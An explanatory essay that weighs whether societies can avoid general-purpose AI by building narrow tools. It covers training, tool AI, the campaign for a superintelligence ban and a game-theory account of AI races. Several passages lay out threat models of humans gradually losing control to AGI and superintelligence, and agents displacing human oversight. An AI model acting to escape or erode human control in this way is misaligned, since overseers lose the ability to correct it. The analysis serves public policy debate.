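# Whether general-purpose AI can be avoided by building narrow tools

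## What general-purpose and narrow AI are, and what avoiding one would mean

General-purpose AI can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of distinct tasks. Narrow AI does one task or works within one limited domain. Some researchers and campaigners want societies to build powerful AI for particular jobs but not AI that is competent at nearly everything. Others reply that nobody can avoid generality, or that avoiding it would mean giving up too much.

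Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a familiar example of a specialised system. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the model predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold cannot write an email about the result, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do that as well as build a website, fill in forms on a screen or work on a proof. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve problems that had long been open.

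### How developers train each kind

Both systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They choose a score that measures how well the network is doing, run examples through the network, and let an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, illustrates training with image recognition. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

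A narrow model's examples and score both come from a single job. A protein model learns from sequences whose structures laboratories have already measured, and it is scored on how close its predicted structures come to the measured ones. A weather model learns from decades of past observations and is scored on the gap between its forecast and the actual weather. Aguirre thinks developers could probably construct such a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that people can do, and train a narrow system to do it better than people. The "well-defined" condition matters a good deal because it is much easier to score a folded protein than a good policy or a fair contract.

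A general model is trained on far broader material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text includes web pages, reference works, source code and material that other AI models generated. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of the work they do.

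In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the weights. The model gains broad abilities because the data contain the products of so many kinds of work. To predict the next line of a computer program well, it has to learn something about programming, and the same is true of chemistry answers and translations. Aguirre makes this point against people who argue that language models are narrow because they only predict words.

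The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers usually measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of calculations involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Aguirre estimates that the leading models of 2024 used 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He calculates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, that many calculations would take around a billion years.

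Developers then train this base model further to make it usable. They fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reward the answers that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, they reward correct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes how this kind of reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason through many intermediate steps before it replies. Developers can also connect the finished model to a browser, a memory and other software so it can carry out a task over many steps. A system that pursues goals this way with little oversight is an AI agent.

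Training a general-purpose model can produce skills that its developers did not aim for. Anthropic did not specifically train its Claude Opus 5 model for cybersecurity, yet it outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in cyber tests. Anthropic attributes the model's skill there to general gains. A chess program may play moves that no human foresaw, but it will go on playing chess, whereas even the kinds of things a general model can do may surprise its makers. Aguirre builds this difference into his definition of narrow AI. A developer who wants a general model without a particular dangerous skill therefore cannot rely on not teaching it that skill.

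### Generality, autonomy and capability

Arguments about advanced AI often conflate generality, capability and autonomy. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, capability is how well it handles them, and autonomy is the degree to which it plans and acts over time without human direction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems on separate 0-to-5 scales for autonomy and generality.

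| System | Autonomy | Generality | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | The board game Go |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | Driving and navigation |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | Advice, translation, code and other language tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | Language, computer use and analysis |

The scores are the two researchers' own judgements, and all four systems are old by the standards of 2026. The scores still show that a system can act with little supervision without being very general, since the car acts with the least supervision of the four but is narrower than either language model. Neither score measures capability. AlphaGo is near the bottom for generality but plays Go better than people do.

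Autonomy is also partly a matter of choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) holds the model, its tools, its environment and the user's request fixed and varies only the user's role, which gives five levels of autonomy from the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, memory or reasoning can also change the profile of a system whose underlying model stays the same, so an assistant can become an agent without anyone training a new model.

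"Tool AI" means AI that people use and direct and that does not pursue goals on its own. It may be narrow or general. Aguirre's version combines narrow systems with general-purpose models of roughly human ability, under guaranteed control. Someone who campaigns for tool AI may therefore not object to generality itself.

Generality comes in degrees. "Levels of AGI", a well-known scheme from Google DeepMind, grades performance from "emerging" through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", but it sorts breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and use a scale that runs from a single speciality, through a family of closely related tasks and then several different domains, to everything people can do with their minds.

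Structural biology models are hard to classify as either general-purpose or narrow. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) counts as general-purpose any AI that can perform a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks, even if they all fall within one domain such as structural biology, and it lists AlphaFold 3 as an example alongside GPT-4o. Aguirre (2025) puts AlphaFold under narrow AI in a table of definitions. The second safety report keeps the broad usage on the grounds that developers can adapt models of protein structure to other work, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing certain peptides. Such a model would plausibly be at level 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, along with the self-driving car.

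So a ban on "general-purpose AI" as the safety reports define it would cover some of the tools that advocates of narrow AI want to keep. Under the 2025 definition, a general model also remains general-purpose after a company adapts it to a narrower set of tasks. A hospital assistant used only for radiology can therefore count as general-purpose if it was adapted from a general model.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people across nearly all of it. Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's to outdoing the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Aguirre's "full" AGI must perform at least as well as top experts in essentially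 everything, a standard he says no individual human meets. He also mentions leaked documents that reportedly defined AGI, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. The Google DeepMind scheme, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records, considers only what a system can do, not whether it is conscious.

Because these definitions differ so much, people can agree about what the machines do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Bengio and colleagues called AGI hypothetical in February 2026. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people would later date its arrival to about the time of GPT-6 Astra, according to Fast Company Middle East.

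### What avoiding general-purpose AI could mean

Avoiding general-purpose AI could mean never training general models, training them without releasing them, or releasing them with restrictions. An argument that one of these is hopeless may not apply to the others.

The most thorough way to avoid general-purpose AI is never to train it. Developers would use only narrow data and narrow goals, so there would be no general model for anyone to steal, leak or misuse. Few concrete proposals go that far. Aguirre, for example, would cap the computation used to train and run AI, which would stop the most powerful general models but allow weaker ones. It is also too late to avoid training the general models that already exist. Companies could switch off those that run on their own servers, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has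 put online for download.

Companies already train models without releasing them, at least for a time. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before launching it. It restricted access at first, with encryption for saved copies of the model and monitoring that could page a human to stop the model's work. The company's rules required safeguards even for internal use because the model was skilled at hacking and could act alone. Companies may keep some models internal for longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

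A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, welcomes the idea but would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days first, because he thinks wide use would help developers improve alignment (getting models to act as people intend). In his view, secrecy is part of the danger, so training models without releasing them would make matters worse.

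Developers commonly release general-purpose models with limits on who can use them and how. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software, and put Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, describes the same arrangement. Because the weights are identical, the limits come from the safeguards and the choice of customers, and the underlying model keeps its full capability. The limits also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Bengio and colleagues observe that users can more easily remove safeguards from open-weight models and run them where nobody is monitoring. Limiting release therefore avoids certain uses and users of general-purpose AI, but not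 general-purpose AI itself.

As of December 2026, general models exist and a large part of the world uses them. Bengio and colleagues counted almost a billion users, based on evidence up to the end of 2025. The models have since become much stronger. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Companies also have unreleased models. The question is therefore whether to go further, stop at about the present level, or withdraw what people already use.

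### Why older technologies come into the argument

The claim that nobody can avoid generality depends on how companies and governments behave when a technology looks feasible and useful. AI is a single, unfinished test case, so both sides turn to earlier technologies. They look for examples of technological restraint, meaning a decision not to develop, or not to deploy, a technology that seemed feasible and useful. Aguirre cites limits on nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, among others.

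One sound example of restraint would refute the claim that societies never hold back from a technology. But it would not show that they would hold back from AI unless the older technology resembled AI in whatever made restraint possible, such as how easily outsiders could detect a violation or how little people gave up by abstaining.

Dual-use and general-purpose technologies are two categories that help with the comparison. A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful, usually military, uses. Nuclear fission powers reactors and bombs, and an AI model's skill at finding software flaws can help engineers fix them or thieves exploit them. Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it throughout the economy, as they do electricity. General-purpose AI does not automatically meet this definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that the technology must have broad uses, keep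 improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions that build on it, so a general model that never left its laboratory would not qualify.

AI can fairly be called both a dual-use and a general-purpose technology, which makes the precedents hard to apply. Uranium enrichment is dual-use, but most offices and factories never had a reason to want it. Electricity reached nearly all of them, but it is not primarily a weapon.

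## The case for building only narrow tools

The idea that AI should remain a tool is older than today's general-purpose models. Its early defenders argued that a machine could be extremely capable without pursuing goals of its own, and they did not object to generality. Campaigners later added the claim that people could get most of what they want from AI without building AGI.

### Tool AI and AI services

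Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the best-known early version of this argument in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). In assessing the institute, a small organisation trying to work out how to give a future AI safe goals, he complained that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

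Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could usually have a program display the action instead of carrying it out, since almost all existing software already worked that way. Such a program would sometimes misread a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick its user.

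Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, had argued that even a machine that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and said it did not explain why ordinary software did not need goals. He also considered the worry that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore theories of safe goals too, so security measures to stop them would be more useful.

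He had in mind a "tool-AGI" that would be as general as any agent. Today's language models only partly fit his distinction. A model can write out a plan and leave a person to act on it, as he wanted. But he assumed programmers would write the scoring of options as a separate step they could inspect, and nobody writes a neural network's calculations that way.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by looking at how developers make AI. He observed that AI research is itself a collection of tasks. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate those too, and progress will speed up without any single system rewriting itself. Developers would use AI services to interpret requests, suggest designs, build and test systems, and monitor them in use. Whenever someone needed a new ability,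 these services would produce another service to supply it, until the whole collection covered nearly everything. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, and in slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he equated automated service development with general intelligence.

Drexler used translation as his example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. A translator takes in one text, produces another and stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge at translating. The service also doesn't need to contain the machinery that developed it, so engineers can test a stable product before release. Drexler concluded that a general agent able to transform itself would add little to what AI services already offered, and that people would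 have little incentive to build one.

Drexler expected services to reach superintelligence and did not propose stopping short of it. He warned that they could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen people with bad intentions. He also expected general agents to be harder to build than collections of services. That claim now looks weaker, because one language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers routinely turn such models into agents.

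### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre does propose stopping. He is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Keep the Future Human* starts from three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, roughly what "capability" meant above. In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only people combined high levels of all three, and that a machine that did so could replace a person, while other AI could only help people.

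Aguirre expects people to lose control gradually. Companies and armies would hand decisions to AGI because their rivals did and because its advice kept proving good, until the people in charge were approving plans they could not understand. AGI would also be better than its makers at designing AI, so competition and the systems' own work would lead to superintelligence, which Aguirre thinks nobody could control. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does, and then, to illustrate a larger gap, a fern in charge of General Motors.

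Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. His comparison of people to ferns and AI to General Motors leaves out that people design and train AI, and how much control that gives them is disputed. His case does not rest entirely on control being impossible, since he thinks even obedient AGI would concentrate power, displace workers on a huge scale and give rival states a reason to fight.

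His appendix lists examples and counterexamples of each property. MuZero, in the table below, is a Google DeepMind program that learned several games, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model that was new when he wrote.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Yes | No | Not stated |
| AlphaFold | Not stated | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No |
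| MuZero | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

Only full AGI and superintelligence combine all three, and Aguirre knew of no existing example of either. Such a system could run a company or do original research without help. He would not build one until people have the scientific understanding to do it safely and have decided together to do it.

Aguirre would permit everything else, with more care for systems that combine more of the properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, a small language model is only general, and AlphaGo is only capable. Systems with two of the properties include a self-driving car, a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, and a highly capable general "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action. Aguirre would also permit general systems at about human level, as well as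 systems assembled from components that each fall well short of AGI, an arrangement close to Drexler's. Caps on computation and stricter liability would enforce the boundary. Because his proposal would still allow chatbots, "only narrow tools" describes it loosely.

Aguirre raises two difficulties in his own notes. The first is that the properties are hard to separate. Pushing hard on any of them tends to raise the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately weak at planning, or training oracles to avoid questions about what to do. The second is that some narrow systems are dangerous. He compares such a tool to a chainsaw, which he says is still different from a pet tiger, and he would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

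The overlap may no longer be empty. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eighteen months after the essay, and by the appendix's definitions it is plausibly strong in all three properties. It may still fall short of Aguirre's "full" AGI, but anyone who applies his test today has to decide what to do about a product already on sale.

### From an argument to a campaign

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, has taken the case to larger audiences. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) quotes him telling a conference in Lisbon that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". A month earlier, his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) made the argument at more length, opposing the strategy of having the United States and its allies race China to AGI. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because he thinks both countries would lose if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it, whereas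 the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He proposes that each country set safety standards for AI tools out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and let companies sell whatever meets them. To get approval for AGI, its makers would have to quantify the risk and show that it was low enough. The United States and China would later harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

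Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. This makes tools controllable by definition, and AGI would itself become a tool if somebody learned to control it. The definition describes what Tegmark wants, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a particular general model qualifies. His later definition is easier to apply. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), a summary of another Lisbon talk, he now uses almost the same three properties as Aguirre and accepts systems with one or two of them, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars.

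Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, favours specialised systems because he thinks today's general models are too unreliable to deserve so much of the industry's money, whereas Aguirre and Tegmark fear that general AI will become too capable. Marcus also thinks that engineers who design a system for a defined problem can build in the relevant knowledge and check the results. Someone can accept his recommendation without believing that AGI is near. The progress of general models during 2026 has weakened his complaint more in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than in work where answers are hard to check.

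Many of these people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition should not be lifted before scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". According to an introductory note, innovative AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

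FLI published the statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg Government covered it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories that day, and the total later passed 71,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the retired US admiral Mike Mullen. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

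The signatories did not all interpret the statement the same way. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and wanted controllable tools instead. Bengio described what researchers would have to do to advance safely towards superintelligence. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The sentence they signed does not forbid AGI that falls short of superintelligence, or the general models now in use, so a signature is weak evidence of support for building only narrow tools.

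FLI released a US poll with the statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark claims that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, apparently by counting everyone outside that 5%. That group would also include people who were unsure or only wanted some regulation, so 64% is the better guide to opinion on superintelligence.

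A similar coalition restated the demand in March 2026 in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. The declaration has 34 principles, including ones on concentrated power and corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). One is a ban on superintelligence until the public gives democratic approval and scientists confirm that companies can build it safely, The Mainstream (2026) reports.

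The declaration mainly contrasts AI that replaces people with AI that extends what they can do. This differs from the distinction between general and narrow AI, because a narrow translation system can put translators out of work, and a general assistant can help a doctor who remains in charge.

### The argument in three premises

The case for tools comes down to three claims:

1. Tools that people control can deliver most of the benefits they want from AI.
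2. The gravest risks arise when a highly capable system is also broad and autonomous.
3. Societies can choose which technologies to build.

If these claims are all true, people could decline to build AGI, give up fairly little and avoid the worst dangers. Any of them could be false, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The claim about benefits would be in doubt if narrow systems fell steadily behind general ones at the jobs people care about most, or if developers could make strong narrow systems only by training a general model first. Tegmark's own technical proposal comes close to the second case. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests using the most powerful neural networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, then extracting what they have learned into verified code and deploying only the code. The public would get a safe tool, but a laboratory might still hold the powerful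 network.

Evidence about biology matters most for the claim about risk. If a narrow model for designing viruses or toxins could help someone kill very large numbers of people, a catastrophe would not require general AI. Aguirre's remark about virology suggests that he takes this possibility seriously. Experiments on how easily people can turn a passive general model into an agent also matter. If the conversion takes an afternoon, a ban on systems that combine all three properties would offer little protection as long as capable general oracles were permitted.

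History is the main test of whether societies can choose not to build a technology. Aguirre points out that no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible, and Tegmark cites the bans on human cloning. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has argued from a longer list of such cases. Aguirre notes that the militaries decided for themselves, and he admits that the record of stopping major powers from developing something they badly want "isn't great". The strongest evidence would therefore be cases in which a state wanted a weapon, could have built it and still held back. Because major powers are so hard to stop, Aguirre says that at least China and the United States must each decide independently against superintelligence before an agreement can reassure them about each other.

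### Which benefits have come from narrow systems

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre writes that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He reasons that people have barely begun to use the AI they have, and that many of the most capable systems, including those for speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow. Since physics and medicine already have human researchers, he would give them better instruments rather than build a "server farm full of a million digital geniuses". Tegmark lists gains such as new medicines and fewer road deaths, but he mostly presents them as things tool AI can do and gives no figures for what it has done.

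Weather forecasting is the best example for advocates of building only narrow tools. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a machine-learning model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The model is clearly narrow, and forecasters can check each prediction against the weather that follows.

The evidence on driving is promising but less settled. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. However, the company's own researchers did much of that work, and the cars operate in a limited number of places. Deaths are harder to measure because American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles per death, so a small fleet cannot quickly show a large reduction. A driverless car is also highly autonomous, so this is a success for narrow AI but not for AI that leaves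 every action to a person.

Narrow tools do help develop drugs, but their contribution comes early in the process. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and biologists use its predictions routinely. Tegmark describes the prize as recognising AI's "potential to revolutionize medicine", and this is still only potential. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists choose what to try, but the compound they choose must still be shown to be safe and effective in patients, and most candidates fail at that stage. Some of the remaining work, such as reading the literature, writing analysis code and planning experiments, involves many different tasks and suits a general model better.

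Other gains, including those in programming and GPT-6 Astra's help with open mathematical problems, have come mainly from general models. Tegmark counts personalised education among the rewards of tool AI, but a tutor that can answer any question in any subject is a general system. His MIT group also uses language models in its work on having AI write programs together with proofs that they are correct. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as tool AI.

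Narrow systems have done best where developers had plenty of data and a clear way to score the result, while general models have supplied most of the benefit where the work varies from one request to the next. So the claim that tools can provide most of what people want is much more convincing when "tools" include general models under human control. Narrow systems alone have a record of success in some valuable sciences and services, but not in programming, tutoring or most office work. Nobody has measured how much of the total benefit comes from each kind of system, so "almost everything" remains Aguirre's judgement.

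He accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer to arrive under his plan, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that waiting is safer, because people can still build AGI later and "almost everyone" will then share the rewards, while an uncontrollable system could not be undone. Tegmark thinks another couple of decades would be worth the wait. However, about 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during such a delay. AGI might have saved many of them or very few, and it might have killed a great many more, so the case for waiting depends heavily on estimates of the danger.

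## The case that general-purpose AI cannot or should not be avoided

Some critics of the case for narrow tools think general-purpose AI cannot be avoided, because someone will build it whatever everyone else decides. Others think it should not be avoided, because people would lose too much without it. A person can hold either view without the other, for example by fearing general-purpose AI but still expecting it, or by believing that governments could stop it but hoping that they do not.

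### Whether somebody will build it anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He called this the technological completion conjecture.

He accepts that funding one field and neglecting another changes which abilities arrive first. But as long as research in general continues, instruments and understanding keep improving, until somebody reaches the neglected ability indirectly or the direct route becomes easy enough to take with very little effort. A ban on training general models, for example, would not stop engineers from making faster chips for weather forecasting or researchers from finding better ways to train narrow systems, so the banned models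 would probably become cheaper to build each year.

Bostrom sees two ways the conjecture could be false. Some ability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might continue research but never develop something they could, which is what a permanent ban on AGI would have to achieve. The conjecture has no deadline, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Campaigners such as Tegmark and Aguirre could therefore accept the conjecture, since they want to delay AGI rather than rule it out forever.

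Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, goes much further. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago finds four claims in a Mechanize post: people discover technologies rather than shape them, nobody controls the direction of technology, full automation is inevitable, and full automation is desirable. If the first three were true, there would be little point in arguing for the fourth. Drago answers that societies have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, urges American states to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

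These replies are enough to reject the claim that nobody can ever steer technology. Whether restraint on AI would last depends on how much companies and states would gain by abandoning it.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued against Karnofsky's tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), saying that one way to gain an advantage is to remove the person who approves each action. He expects agents to outcompete tools because they are worth more to their users and learn better.

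The commercial half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person's checks take up a share *h* of the time, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each share trade, faster software can at most double the speed, while a rival firm without a supervisor has no such limit. The supervisor may also come to contribute little. In chess contests that allow computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as minor as a misplaced click.

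Branwen argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a hard case and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions absent from those games. Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so it should match any tool and sometimes beat it, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

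Much of this has come true. Companies sell agents for programming and office work, and they use reinforcement learning to train their leading models. But Branwen's argument is about how autonomous a system is, not how broad it is. AlphaGo learned by acting and can still only play Go. So the argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a general system that only gives advice, but a much smaller one for anyone who wants narrow systems, since some of those already act autonomously.

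Some of the firmest opponents of AGI agree with him about the pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to keep superintelligence a docile tool, so they conclude that governments should stop its development.

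Regulators can also remove the competitive advantage. An airline could save money by flying a large passenger jet with one pilot, but the rules require two, and no airline falls behind by complying. That works when the rules cover every competitor, which is much harder to arrange when the competitors are states.

### One model instead of thousands

Companies want breadth as well as autonomy because separate tools take too much work to build. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen quotes, Bostrom says it would be infeasible to write special software for every task a general intelligence could profitably do. It would take so long that some of the tasks would have changed before programmers finished. Software that learned new tasks on its own would avoid this problem.

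To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a general model costs $500 million to train and $100,000 to adapt to each job, while a narrow system costs $5 million per job. Narrow systems are cheaper in total for up to about 100 jobs. For 1,000 jobs, the general model costs $600 million and the narrow systems cost $5 billion.

Drexler would reply that AI services can produce new services cheaply. If they reduced the cost of a narrow system to $200,000, the general model would not pay for itself until it had 5,000 jobs. Such cheap production has become more plausible now that AI writes so much software, although the models that write it are general. Aguirre's proposal for stricter liability would instead raise the cost of the general model. A company counts its own savings but not the danger to everybody else, and liability would add some of that danger to its costs.

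### The race argument

No court can impose liability on a rival state. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) writes that when a country in the past adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries were strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A world order with a single decision-maker at the top would be the exception, because it would have no outside competitor.

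Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, writes that restricting AI in America "simply gives an advantage to actual tyrants", by which he means the Chinese Communist Party. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*

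A payoff table shows why the argument is persuasive. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build AGI. Building it subtracts 2 points from a state's payoff. If only one builds, it gains a lead worth 8 points and the other loses 8. If both build, neither gets a lead. The numbers are illustrative, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −8, 6 |
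| A builds | 6, −8 | −2, −2 |

A does better by building whatever B does, because it gets 6 rather than 0 if B abstains and −2 rather than −8 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both states build and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they'd get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain is unreliable because each state gains by breaking it.

The table assumes that building AGI is safe for the builder. Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race because he rejects that assumption. Suppose that if either state builds, there is a 50% chance that people lose control of the system, and that this leaves both states at −20 whatever else they gained or spent. The average results are now:

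| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −14, −7 |
| A builds | −7, −14 | −11, −11 |

A state that builds alone now expects to lose 7 points, so if B abstains, A should abstain too. But if B builds, A still does slightly better by building, because it expects to lose 11 points rather than 14. Each state does best by matching the other. An agreement could therefore hold without either state acting against its own interests, as long as each could check that the other was keeping to it.

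With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 23%. Warnings may not stop the race unless they convince both governments that the danger is that high. If B's leaders put the chance at 10%, they expect to gain 3.4 points by building alone, and they will build whatever A does. A's leaders, who still put it at 50%, will then do better by building too.

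The restraint side can also argue that two programmes in a hurry may be more dangerous than one, because each has a reason to skip safety work. If the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80% when both states build, each gets −16.4, which is worse than the −14 it would get by staying out. Abstaining is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

The race argument therefore depends on an estimate of danger, which its supporters often leave out, and on what winning means. RAND, an American research organisation, describes five races in AI, including one to manage large-scale risks, and points out that accidents and misuse reduce a country's benefits from AI.

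### What people would give up

Even if governments could stop general AI, people might be worse off without it, because they could miss out on large medical gains. Bostrom's shorter essay describes superintelligence as the last invention people would need to make, because it would be better than they are at science. He thinks control over the biochemistry of ageing could greatly prolong healthy life, and he calculates that people who kept the yearly risk of death they had at 20 would live for about a thousand years on average.

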